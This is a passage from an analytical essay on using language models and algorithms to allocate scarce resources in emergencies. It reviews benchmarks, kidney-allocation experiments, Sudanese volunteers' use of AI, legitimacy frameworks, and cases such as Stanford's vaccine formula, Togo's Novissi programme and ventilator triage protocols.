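Most of the tools in RAND's survey supply pieces that a person still has to put together. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can plan how to combine such tools. The researchers gathered 26 published tools, for jobs such as forecasting rain, estimating flood depth and assessing damaged buildings, and had experts specify which outputs can feed which tools. From this they built 233 tasks. Each task describes a need in plain language, and the model has to reply with the complete chain of tools, one to nine steps long, in the right order and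 with the right input to each.

A plan counts as correct only if every tool, input and link matches the reference plan. The team tested 14 models with five prompting methods. Six of the models appear below.

| Model | Plan written in one pass | Best score | Method behind the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68% | 73% | Comparing several partial plans |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67% | 67% | One pass |
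| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 58% | 67% | Reasoning in writing first |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 66% | Tree search guided by the model's own ratings |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 66% | Alternating reasoning with the choice of a tool |
| Ministral-3B | 10% | 37% | Alternating reasoning with the choice of a tool |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's capacity limits its performance more than the way it is prompted does. The gap between the top and bottom rows supports this, but Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, equalled GPT-5.4's best score when used with the right method. That matters to agencies that have to work without an internet connection, since a small model can run on a local computer. Some methods can also lower a model's score. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason in writing first, its score fell from 58 to 36 percent, apparently because the long reasoning interfered with the strict format of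 the final plan.

Scores fell steeply as the chains grew longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but completed only 53 to 61 percent of four-step tasks, depending on the method. Part of the difficulty must come from the way steps depend on one another, because independent errors adding up over four steps would cause a smaller drop. A model that independently got each step right 95 percent of the time would still complete 81 percent of four-step plans.

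The team also recorded the first mistake in each of the 8,523 failed plans. With four of the five methods, more than half of the failures began with the wrong tool, and about three in ten with a wrong input to the right tool. Most of the rest began with unnecessary steps. The wrong tool was often similar to the right one. The set includes separate tools for finding anomalies in forests and in cities, and for detecting objects in fog and in low light. Mistakes like these worry me more than crashes, because a tool meant for forests may run on a picture of a city and return a plausible map.

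DisasterBench may understate what a working system could do. The models never ran a tool, so they had no error messages to learn from, and a sound plan that differed from the reference would have failed. The newest models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, and stronger ones, including GPT-6, have come out since. The scores therefore show where models went wrong in the first part of 2026 and don't limit what later models could achieve. The tasks also covered how to produce information, and none asked a model to decide who gets what.

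Scheduling is closer to allocation. *Autonomous Collaborative Scheduling of Time-dependent UAVs, Workers and Vehicles for Crowdsensing* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines how to survey a disaster area with drones, their operators and the vehicles that recharge them. A drone can complete a task only when an operator meets it at the site, and can recharge only when a vehicle meets it at a charging point. Any of the three may drop out at any time. Han and colleagues say that language models often struggle to reason about highly complex problems, and they built a specialised algorithm instead, which took less than ten seconds for each scheduling decision. Their remark is weak evidence, because it comes in a summary of earlier research and they name no language model among the methods they compared with their algorithm.

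Whether a model may use other software matters a great deal in such tests. *R-ConstraintBench* (2025), a test of scheduling under many interacting rules, denies models any specialised tools to isolate their own reasoning. An emergency office has no reason to restrict a model this way. It can have the language model formulate the problem and let a solver find the schedule. The main risk is then that the model formulates the problem incorrectly.

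### Naming the aims

A solver can only account for objectives that someone has written down, so a tool that reminded officials of forgotten aims would be valuable. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert examined whether language models can list the objectives of organisational and policy decisions. They took six studies from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which professional analysts had drawn up objectives, asked language models to do the same for those decisions, and rated the results on nine criteria. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2, according to *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

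Most of the objectives made sense individually, but the sets were badly flawed. Simon and Siebert found that the sets often left out important considerations, included inessential ones and repeated themselves. The models also kept listing means objectives, even when told not to. A means objective matters only because it leads to something else. In the storm-hit county, "deliver generators quickly" is a means to the end "prevent deaths".

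Scoring plans on both aims and the means of achieving them distorts the ranking, because it counts the same benefit more than once. Suppose an official scores each plan on deaths prevented, speed of delivery and number of trucks on the road, and adds up the scores. Trucks matter because they speed up delivery, and speed matters because it prevents deaths, so the total counts preventing deaths three times. If fair treatment of remote villages is scored only once, a fairer plan may lose to one it would have beaten if each aim had been counted once.

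When the researchers asked a model to reason step by step and then revise its lists in response to expert criticism, they became shorter, more focused and better organised. Ralph Keeney, who pioneered the method of analysis behind the nine criteria, looked at two of the machine-made lists and said both were "better than most individuals could create". He still advised against using either for a proper analysis.

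His first remark may matter more than the second in an emergency office, where staff without a machine's list would often have no list at all. Simon and Siebert propose a four-step procedure. According to *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, from MCI, Siebert's university in Innsbruck, it begins with decision-makers writing their own objectives. The model then produces a separate set, and the two are merged. This order lets people record what they care about before a fluent list can influence them. It also takes time, so a county would do better to go through it in a quiet month than on the night of the storm.

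### Ranking patients

Language models also choose when asked directly which of two people should get something. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared those choices with human ones. Kidney allocation involves scarcity but not emergency, since patients wait on lists for months or years under standing rules. The comparison is still useful here because it isolates the value judgment of which of two patients should get a single kidney, given a few facts about each.

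The team reused scenarios from earlier experiments with people. In one set of 14, the patients differ in age, alcohol consumption before diagnosis and number of dependent family members. Each model answered the whole set 60 times. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two versions of DeepSeek.

When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker. When only the number of dependents differed, most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek agreed with most people in that case, but not when age and drinking differed as well.

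Another experiment, by Dickerson and colleagues, tested how models combine several facts about a patient. The models chose between every pair of eight patients, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers compared these choices with those of 289 people. People and models agreed on the top two and bottom two patients. Among the other four, people tended to give more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models did the reverse.

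Some models decided by one attribute, whatever the others were. Both DeepSeek versions always chose the younger patient, whereas people would sometimes pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. A strict order like this isn't wrong in itself. Sperling's flood model also uses one, putting urgent tasks first, but she took it from relief practitioners and wrote it down where anyone can dispute it. Nobody chose DeepSeek's order for allocating kidneys, and a hospital would discover it only by running an experiment like this one.

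The models disagreed with most people more often when people were themselves divided. In scenarios where one patient was better on every count, over 90 percent of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. In scenarios built to be controversial, which are the kind where hospitals are most likely to want advice, most models often disagreed with the human majority. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to the time a patient had already spent waiting.

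The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. Across the 14 scenarios, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent for the models. Some gap might be expected when many people are compared with a single program, but Dickerson and colleagues argue that it still matters, because anyone who deployed a model would use the same one for every case, and its fixed tendencies would become the policy. Uniformity can be a virtue in rationing, since equal treatment means that like cases get like answers, but only if someone with the right to adopt the rule has done so.

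People sometimes could not decide between two patients, and a good share of their answers used the option of flipping a coin when it was available. The models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people. Rewording this option, for example as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference overall. Fine-tuning some smaller models on human choices made them choose neither patient more often, but mostly in the wrong cases.

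Hesitation is useful information, even though somebody has to choose in an emergency and a coin toss may look like an evasion. A clinical officer who sees that her colleagues are split on a case knows to look at it again or pass it on. She gets no such signal from a tool that recommends one patient with the same confidence every time. These results come from simplified scenarios and from people in mostly Western, educated and wealthy populations, and newer models may behave differently.

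The kidney scenarios specify which facts the model should weigh, but a model can also be biased by something that should make no difference. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ticona and Anastasopoulos in which a language model assigned markedly different levels of urgency to the same simulated crisis when it was described in a different language. If a dispatcher ranked requests by such a rating, two households in the same danger could wait for different lengths of time because one wrote in a language the model handled worse. The bias would go unnoticed unless someone submitted the same case in both languages.

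### What volunteers in Sudan hand over and what they keep

Ali and colleagues also describe how people use these tools while lives depend on their work, which benchmarks can't show. They studied Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer network that provides food, medical help and shelter during the war that began in April 2023. The network has more than 700 rooms and over 26,000 responders. The researchers surveyed 89 volunteers, then interviewed 15 in August and September 2026. Nine of the 15 had used language models in their work.

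Of the 89, 49 used such tools for the network's work, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. ChatGPT and Gemini were the most common, usually on a personal phone. The uses named most often were translation (22 of the 49), data analysis (21) and social media posts (20). The most common reasons people gave for not using the tools were that they did not know how, did not trust the output or lacked a reliable connection. One interviewee saw no need because someone else in his room already handled the data and reports.

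Some volunteers turned to a model when the fighting put experts out of reach. One man checking the solar panels at a dialysis centre had no measuring tape and doubted he could ever return. He used Gemini to estimate from photographs whether shadows would fall on the panels, then took the result to the engineer, who had already allowed for the problem. Another volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter when the journey to a doctor could kill her. He said the quickest thing would be to ask a model because nobody nearby could help, which also means nobody nearby could check its answer.

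Volunteers were much less willing to rely on a model to identify what people needed. A woman who coordinates medical work used one to organise her material but not to come up with projects, because it "does not know the actual situation". She asked the volunteers on the spot instead. Another interviewee said that a project budgeted at $600 to $1,000 could be out of date within a week as prices and exchange rates moved. He treated the model's figures as a rough guide and left the final decision to someone on the ground. This kind of knowledge has often not been written down when the decision is made, so even a much better model could not look it up.

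Interviewees also described withholding information about people from language models. A woman who runs services for women stored lists of beneficiaries online but would not upload them to a model, even to convert a handwritten list into a document. She would not upload account numbers or payments to volunteers either. Another volunteer had a model write the overview and objectives of a project, then added the names and budget himself. Practice may be looser, because three other interviewees who described similar limits also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. It was unclear whether they had removed identifying details first.

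For some people, carrying a phone was dangerous even before they typed anything. A medical volunteer who had worked on the front line used to hide his phone or leave it at the hospital, because armed men searched phones for signs of support for the other side. He was arrested during that time, but they did not find his phone.

Seventy-one percent of respondents agreed that they usually need to verify a model's output before using it, and only 42 percent agreed that its information is usually accurate. Sixty-three percent agreed that in urgent situations they could not rely on the tools without human review, while 21 percent disagreed. Ali and colleagues recruited through the network's own contacts and warn against generalising from these figures. They also relied on what volunteers told them, since all but one of the interviewees invited to share a screen declined for security and privacy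 reasons.

The tools can affect allocation even when volunteers use them only for paperwork, because the rooms buy food with donors' money, and a proposal or report in good English helps to bring that money in. One team wrote a proposal itself and had a model arrange the material and make the tables, but the donors told the team they thought a machine had written the whole thing. The study does not establish that this cost the team any funding, but several volunteers feared that such doubts could.

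## Why is a workable plan not yet a legitimate decision?

Some of the volunteers in Sudan feared that donors would distrust a sound proposal because a machine seemed to have written it. People who go without a generator or a hospital bed can raise a stronger doubt. They may agree that the authority's plan would work and still ask why they should have to accept it.

Four arguments distinguish a workable plan from a legitimate decision. Models leave out things that matter, choosing among aims is a value judgment, only some people have the authority to make decisions that bind others, and anyone who loses out should get reasons they can contest. Each argument calls for a different remedy, and some are stronger than others.

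### What the model leaves out

Brill warned that an official who adopts a plan only because it ranked first ignores whatever the objective left out. In the storm-hit county, the objective left out the difference between needing power for dialysis and needing it for an evening of light.

The argument that a model may leave something out is the weakest of the four as an argument about legitimacy. It concerns the quality of the plan, and an analyst can answer it by adding a term for dialysis to the model. Human planners also forget things. Even if a model left out nothing, the county would still have to settle how to weigh the clinic against the school, and who may do the weighing. The argument does establish a duty to look for omissions before adopting a plan, and the people the plan would affect are often best placed to spot them.

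### Lives saved, equal chances and the worst off

Three familiar principles lead to different plans for the county. Serving the most people would provide power to 1,200 but leave the clinic without it. A lottery for the four generators among the eight reachable sites would give everyone the same one-in-two chance. Putting sites with medical equipment first would guarantee power to the clinic and the nursing home but serve only 920 people. All three plans are feasible, and the calculation behind these figures can't show which is right.

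Even the form of a priority rule involves a choice of this kind. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compared two common forms mathematically. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top group before anyone in the next, until supplies run out. Under weighted shares, every group gets a fixed fraction of the supply. A person's chance is then

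chance = (*w* / *W*) × (*S* / *n*), up to a maximum of 1

where *w* is the group's weight, *W* the sum of all the weights, *S* the supply and *n* the number of people in the group.

Suppose a hospital has too few courses of a drug for 30 patients, ten each in groups it labels urgent, serious and stable. The table compares strict ranking with shares weighted 3 to 2 to 1.

| Courses | Chance under strict ranking (urgent, serious, stable) | Chance under weighted shares (urgent, serious, stable) |
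|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100%, 80%, 0% | 90%, 60%, 30% |
| 12 | 100%, 20%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 20% |
| 11 | 100%, 10%, 0% | 55%, 37%, 18% |
| 10 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 33%, 17% |

With 12 courses and strict ranking, an urgent patient is five times as likely as a serious one to get the drug. With 11 courses, an urgent patient is ten times as likely, and with ten, serious patients get nothing. Moon and Guha show that relative gaps between communities can grow without limit in this way as supplies shrink. A community whose members fall mostly into the lower-ranked groups suffers most, even if the rule never mentions that community. Under weighted shares, an urgent patient in this example stays 1.5 times as likely as a serious one to get the drug.

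A doctor could defend these gaps, which Moon and Guha treat as a reason to distrust prioritisation. If urgent patients die without the drug and stable ones recover anyway, using weighted shares to allocate 12 courses leaves four urgent patients untreated while people who didn't need the drug receive it. Whether the gap is unjust or is what the rule should produce depends on what the drug does and how much a community values giving everyone some chance of treatment.

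*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for ranking households for humanitarian aid. Nowak draws a similar lesson from a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining several rankings into one can meet every item on a short list of reasonable requirements. Nowak concludes that breaking a decision down into criteria is itself a normative choice.

The argument has limits. In the kidney experiments by Dickerson and colleagues, people largely agreed when one patient was better off on every count. Officials likewise don't need to consult anyone before discarding a plan that does worse by every standard. And when a community has already settled its rule, as the county board did with medical sites, an official who applies it makes no new value judgment. The argument shows only that somebody must have made the choice, and that a program's output can't replace it.

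### The right to bind other people

Giving a public generator to one applicant denies it to everyone else who asked, and those people need some power over whoever makes the decision. If an official decides, they may have elected her, or a law may define her job and allow a court or a superior to remove her. They have no such power over a program, and usually very little over the company that sold it.

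A county needs a mandate to decide how its emergency equipment is used, because all its residents paid for that equipment and the county stops them from taking it themselves. A passer-by who can save only one of two drowning swimmers doesn't have to ask permission, since he uses only his own strength. An aid agency that distributes donated money is somewhere between these two cases.

A more serious difficulty is that this requirement is easy to meet on paper, because an official entitled to decide can approve whatever the system proposes. Emergency authority is also often weak, since patients don't elect hospital directors and refugees don't elect aid agencies. Entitlement is still necessary, but where it is weak, the decision must rest more on the reasons for it.

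### Reasons that people can contest

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a study of how American law controls expert agencies, explains that nobody can review or contest a government action without understanding it, or sanction anyone for it without knowing who took it. Outsiders therefore need to know the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, and who is responsible for it. A machine-generated plan can leave both unknown if nobody can reconstruct why one site lost out to another and each official involved says someone else was responsible.

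The best-known account of what such reasons require comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who developed it in the late 1990s while studying how American health insurers limit care. They started from the observation that people who disagree about the right principle for rationing may still accept a fair process for choosing one. They called their standard "accountability for reasonableness" and gave it four conditions:

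- **Publicity.** The decision and the grounds for it are open to everyone. The county would publish its medical rule and say that following it serves 280 fewer people.
- **Relevance.** The grounds are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the problem. Powered medical equipment qualifies, and the emergency manager's brother owning a hotel doesn't.
- **Appeal and revision.** People can challenge a decision, and the authority can change it when new evidence or arguments appear. A home whose oxygen machines nobody had recorded could ask for a place on the medical list.
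- **Enforcement.** Some form of regulation, voluntary or public, makes sure that the other three conditions are met.

These conditions suit machine-generated options because they apply to the grounds for a decision, whatever tool helped produce it. But "fair-minded" is vague, and a committee of healthy fifty-year-olds may sincerely agree that age is a relevant reason to refuse an eighty-year-old a ventilator. A process can meet all four conditions and still reach a bad decision. Appeals also come too late to prevent many harms in an emergency, so people often have to contest the rule before it is applied.

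### Values laundering

Suppose the county's emergency manager tells the dialysis clinic that the computer found the optimal plan. Her statement is true, but it hides her decision to judge plans by how many people have power by nightfall. Hiding a value choice behind a technical result is called values laundering. It needn't be deliberate, since a vendor who labels a column "need score" may forget that somebody had to decide what counts as need.

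A manager can identify a value choice in a plan by asking whether a competent analyst with the same data could have chosen differently without making a mistake. No competent analyst would have sent a truck over the washed-out bridge, so removing that site was a technical matter. Many would have counted hours of medical equipment use instead of people, so choosing to count people was a value choice, and the manager owes the clinic an explanation.

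Long before they had computers, officials passed off their own value judgments as requirements of "the guidelines". A written formula can make this harder than a hunch does, but only if people can obtain the formula and read its weights. Nowak argues that a distribution rule written in code should have readable weights and reflect the judgment of many cultures, yet he is withholding the names of his model's seven ethical criteria until August 2030 so that they don't influence participants in the study behind it. That is a sensible precaution for research, and nobody has yet trained the model on real data. But an agency that used the model before the embargo ends could not meet the publicity condition.

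### The case for acting on the best plan

A critic can accept much of this and still think that an emergency is the wrong time for it. The critic can argue from results that before the storm, when nobody knew who would lose power, people would have chosen the rule that serves the most people, because it gave each of them the best chance of being served. Those who lose out then have a reason to accept their loss, because they would have agreed to the risk, and no hearing could give them a better reason.

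Delay can also harm people. If dialysis patients need power within four hours and a hearing takes six, waiting for the hearing decides the matter against them. Procedures tend to grow, which makes delays longer. Caputo describes how the American government took three years to change one number in its standard for fine-particle pollution, after processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. He calls the accumulated burden of such safeguards a "scrutability tax". An emergency agency that adopted all of them would act too late to help.

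The alternative to a formula is often a tired official who may favour people they know. Nowak cites a meta-analysis that found people modestly but consistently favour their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. A fixed rule applies the same weights to a stranger as to a neighbour. Nowak also argues that setting priorities at the scale of humanitarian need has "no manual alternative". By preliminary figures he reports, humanitarian aid from the main donor countries fell by 35.8 percent in real terms in 2025, and appeals that year raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested.

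The argument from results is incomplete, however, because people know some things about themselves before a storm. Someone who needs dialysis three times a week would not agree to a rule that counts her the same as someone who only wants the lights on. Anyone who says the best results justify a plan must first say which results count, and that brings back the disagreement about aims.

Defenders of procedure have a good but incomplete answer to the objection about delay, which is that communities can debate rules in advance. The county board voted on its medical rule a year before the storm, so applying it caused no delay that night. But communities can't foresee every shortage. When something unexpected runs out, defenders of procedure have to concede that an official may act first and explain later, and that waiting for a fairer process can lead to deaths.

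The argument about tired officials supports fixed rules, but a fixed rule doesn't require a machine or secrecy. Someone also has to write the rule, and a program will apply that person's biases consistently to everyone. Defenders of formulas therefore have to concede that somebody must answer for the rule and be able to correct it. Nowak's own safeguard lets the system build a queue for human review but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". This prevents outright refusals by machine, but when the money runs out at place 5,000, the system has in effect refused the applicant it put at place 20,000.

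### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. Only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the priority list, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), a republished ProPublica report. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that many residents regularly treated Covid-19 patients. That same week, Stanford had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care duty. The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders that the list included some senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

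Residents blamed two features of the formula. They received no points for "location" because they had no assigned one, such as a nursing unit, and they lost more points for being young, according to an email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). The missing location was an omission that nobody would defend as a reason to leave a doctor unprotected. Giving points for age was a reasonable value choice, because Covid-19 killed older people far more often. But it favoured those most likely to die if infected over those most likely to be exposed, and the hospital should have justified that priority to its staff.

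Route Fifty and Palo Alto Online quote hospital leaders at length but do not name anyone who wrote or approved Stanford's vaccine allocation formula. Palo Alto Online mentions a vaccine task force, which allegedly left the list unchanged when residents contacted it. Stanford did not answer ProPublica's questions about how it had allocated the vaccines. It also did not tell the health news outlet STAT what had gone wrong, according to PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*.

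Stanford's chief residents wrote on Thursday, 17 December, that by their understanding someone had identified the error on Tuesday, and that a decision had then been made not to revise the plan before its release. The apologies quoted in the two news reports don't address that claim. BigDATAwire (2020) reports that vaccinations began on Friday and that about 100 residents and fellows protested at the hospital. Stanford took "complete responsibility for the errors in the execution" of its plan and said it was revising the plan immediately.

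The word "execution" is a small instance of values laundering, as is one director's statement to the protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". PBS notes that the tool involved no machine learning and only followed instructions that people had written. Karen Hao, who reported on the case for *MIT Technology Review*, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* that the algorithm was not even very complex. If the residents' account is right, the formula worked as written, and the fault was in the rules people wrote.

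The plan failed most of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Residents learned how the scoring worked from an email and had to ask for transparency about it in their letter. The task force offered no effective way to appeal, and only a demonstration worked. On her own initiative, one department head asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident who saw patients and give that resident their place.

The plan's results don't justify it either. Vaccinating people at home ahead of people in intensive care units is a poor result by almost any measure. Urgency is a slightly stronger defense, since the chief medical officer expected enough vaccine for everyone, and halting the first doses would have delayed protection for others. But the hospital promised a revision on the day of the protest. If someone did spot the error on Tuesday, the hospital could have started that revision up to three days earlier.

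The chief residents blamed the failure to act on the lack of residents in decision-making and oversight. A single resident on the task force might well have spotted the problem with locations in time. Trust in the hospital suffered long afterwards. Its residents later voted to unionise, and The Hospitalist traces their concerns back to the vaccine rollout.

### Phone data and cash in Togo

Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, is a harder case for critics of machine ranking. It was launched in April 2020, when lockdowns were keeping many people from working. The government had no register of who was poor, and neither the time nor the resources to build one. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* describes how Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend the programme to rural areas later that year.

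The government aimed to reach the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (its smallest administrative units), and then the poorest people within them. It chose 100 to balance focusing on the poorest villages with not favouring a few regions too heavily. Researchers estimated each canton's wealth from satellite images. They then surveyed thousands of phone users about their households and trained a model to predict poverty from records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The model ranked subscribers, and the budget covered the poorest 29 percent.

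To compare this method with others, the researchers simulated each one on survey data and counted how many of the poorest 29 percent it would miss, which they call the exclusion error. All the methods below were feasible in Togo in 2020.

| Method | Missed in the rural programme | Missed in a hypothetical national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
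| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |

The argument from urgency has real force in the rural programme, where the phone method missed fewer poor people than any other feasible method. It missed 53 percent of them, which isn't unusual. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44 percent. A well-calibrated household test would have missed only 37 percent in the national simulation, but it needed a register that Togo lacked. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary by an anti-poverty research network, also says that traditional methods may do better when more time and data are available.

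These figures should be read cautiously, however, because the rural survey took place by phone and could not measure what households consumed. The researchers instead estimated poverty from assets and family circumstances, an estimate that captures only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationally. They also trained the phone model to predict this estimate, which may make the model look more accurate than it is. When they used measured consumption in the national simulation, the phone method's lead over the canton rule shrank from 14 points to two, although the national setting also differed in other ways.

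The survey also covered only phone subscribers, so the 53 percent leaves out everyone without a phone. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men owned a phone but only 33 percent of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the ranking did not systematically exclude more women than men, but it left out women without phones. Registration was another obstacle. Only about 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. Roughly seven in ten eligible people therefore did not register, so the steps around the model may have excluded more people than the model did.

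Changing the aim also changes what counts as an error. The original rule, which paid informal workers, did worse than a random draw at finding the poorest. But it was meant to help people the lockdown had put out of work, many of whom were not among the poorest. However accurate its predictions, the government would still have had to choose which of those groups to help.

Novissi did much better than Stanford on entitlement, because a government set the aims and its choices are on record. It was weaker at giving reasons. A rejected farmer could learn that the money was for the poorest, but not why her score was too high, since it depended on a complex combination of phone habits. "Poorest occupations first" would have been far easier to explain and contest. Compared with the phone-based system, it would have missed six percentage points more of the poorest in the rural programme, or about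 3,600 people in a scheme for 60,000, but slightly fewer in the national simulation. Some governments would accept missing more of the rural poorest in exchange for a rule that people can understand, while others would consider 3,600 far too many.

The phone method's advantage also fades as its model or data age. When the model or phone records were about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the method had gained over geographic rules. An agency that reused last year's model to save time in a new emergency would lose much of the benefit that had justified using an unexplained score.

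### What the public accepts

Surveys can show whether people accept a decision, but legitimacy also depends on whether they have good reason to accept it. People might accept a value choice presented as a technical one because they didn't notice it, or reject a fair decision because they lost. Still, both sides would find it hard to ignore a public that consistently rejected fixed rules or insisted on open procedures.

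The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in *Managing crises as if no one is watching* (Lenz, 2024, *Public Administration*). In November 2020, 2,630 people in Germany each read one of 18 descriptions of a fictional district struggling with a sudden rise in asylum seekers. The descriptions varied how strictly officials followed the rules, whether they involved volunteers, and whether they took money from other services. Participants then rated four statements about the district's response, such as whether it was justified and whether they would protest against it. Lenz averaged the answers into a legitimacy score from 1 to 7.

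People preferred strict officials to flexible ones, contrary to her expectation. Keeping to the rules scored 3.47 and bending them about 3.07, even though participants had read that the rules caused long delays in housing people. When flexibility led to abuse, the score fell to 2.59. This supports the argument for fixed rules over improvisation and weakens the claim that the public cares only about speed. But people who had volunteered in Germany's real migration crisis of 2015 and 2016 rated strict and flexible officials about equally, perhaps because they had seen what the rules did in practice.

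Involving volunteers and civic groups raised the score by 0.40 compared with excluding them. The gain was still 0.28 when the text described the accountability problems this caused. These results support the chief residents at Stanford, who wanted a place in the process as well as a better list.

Leaving other budgets alone scored only 0.14 higher than moving money from social and youth services to asylum seekers. Lenz calls this a preference for equity over need, but it is weak evidence of how people would share out ventilators or generators, because the money went to a group some respondents may have seen as outsiders. The scenarios also involved no algorithm. Party preference explained as much of the variation in scores as the officials' attitude to rules did, so a district could follow all of these findings and still face a divided public.

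*When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy*, a 2025 talk by Raviv, reports experimental evidence from a national survey in the United States that people accept algorithms more readily in decisions designed to assist. A household that is refused emergency aid may not see the decision as assistance, even though the aid seems designed to assist, because rationing helps some people by turning others away.

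In Finland, *Algorithmic governance* (2025) tested algorithmic decisions in child protection on 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens. Both groups saw the decisions as more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when humans kept discretion over the outcome. This preference for discretion can be compatible with the German preference for strict rules, because the Finnish participants were judging human discretion over an algorithm, while the Germans were judging officials who departed from established law and procedure. People may want published rules and also a person who can step in when a program applies them badly.

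The effects in Finland were larger among administrators than among citizens. Officials who are reassured by a transparent system with a human in charge may therefore overestimate how much it will reassure people who are turned down.

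## How can public values be used to filter the options?

Before an authority can publish the kind of rule that respondents in the German and Finnish surveys seem to favour, it has to turn a value such as care for the worst off into a criterion for removing or ranking options. It can do this in four main ways.

| Form of filter | What it does to the options | Who usually sets it | How it can fail |
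|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Removes every option that breaks it | A legislature, board or professional body, in advance | Tiny differences at the cutoff decide everything, or no option passes |
| Weights | Adds up the scores on several aims, counting some more than others | Analysts, sometimes using a survey | A large gain on one aim hides a total loss on another |
| Separate selector | Scores each option on every aim, then applies a stated formula | Whoever configures the software | The scores measure something other than what the user meant |
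| Panel | Discusses the options and chooses | The authority that appoints the members | It is slow, and membership and voting order affect the result |

Authorities often combine these forms. In the storm-hit county, the board's rule about medical equipment was a hard limit, and the 15 plans that met it were then ranked by the number of people served.

### Limits and points in ventilator rules

Some of the most detailed written filters are the rules for rationing ventilators in crisis standards of care, which guide medical care when need exceeds what hospitals can supply. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight ways of rationing ventilators among the same patients. These include protocols from New York State, the University of California, and groups in Maryland, Pennsylvania and Saskatchewan, as well as a lottery and first come, first served.

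Nearly all such protocols use the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Many then adjust a patient's priority for other illnesses. An exclusion moves the patient into the lowest priority group, whose members get a ventilator only if any are left after everyone else has been served. A milder adjustment adds two or four points to the patient's triage score, which lowers their priority.

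Suppose a patient has grade three heart failure on a four-grade scale, meaning that even light activity brings on symptoms. The Saskatchewan protocol excludes her, while the University of California's adds two points to her score. Her heart failure makes no difference under the other three protocols, because Maryland's and Pennsylvania's count only grade four and New York's list does not mention heart failure. All five protocols were meant to save lives, but they differ on how much heart failure should count and whether it should exclude patients or be weighed with other factors.

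A limit is harshest on patients just past the cutoff. Saskatchewan's protocol, for example, excludes patients with cirrhosis who score above 20 on a standard liver scale, so a patient who scores 20 keeps her place in line, while one who scores 21 goes to the back. Adding points to a patient's score is less harsh, because that patient can still rank ahead of someone whose organs are in worse condition.

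Staff may also be unable to apply a rule as written. Walsh and colleagues could not turn some criteria, such as "advanced and irreversible immunocompromise", into anything they could look up. A less obvious problem is that their simulation counted an organ as normal when its score was missing from the record, which the team says matches practice. Under a rule that favours low scores, an untested patient will rank above an identical patient whose complete results are worrying.

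The patients in the simulation are 2,365 adults whom one New York City hospital system put on ventilators between March and June 2020. The system had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. Rationing starts when demand passes 250 and ends after two consecutive days of surplus. Under most of the rules, the program allocates ventilators at ten each morning and can move a ventilator from one patient to another. The simulation runs 10,000 times for each rule and assumes that anyone who is refused a ventilator or loses one dies. In additional runs, only 70 or 90 percent of the patients who survived in reality die when they are refused a ventilator or lose one.

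No hospital could ethically run this comparison on real patients, so a simulation may be the only way to make it. But Walsh and colleagues describe only the method, and say they will publish the final analyses separately. Their paper therefore leaves open how many patients would have lived under each rule and how often the rules would have chosen different people. The written criteria show that the rules treat some patients very differently, but not which rule saves the most lives.

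### What a weighted sum cannot express

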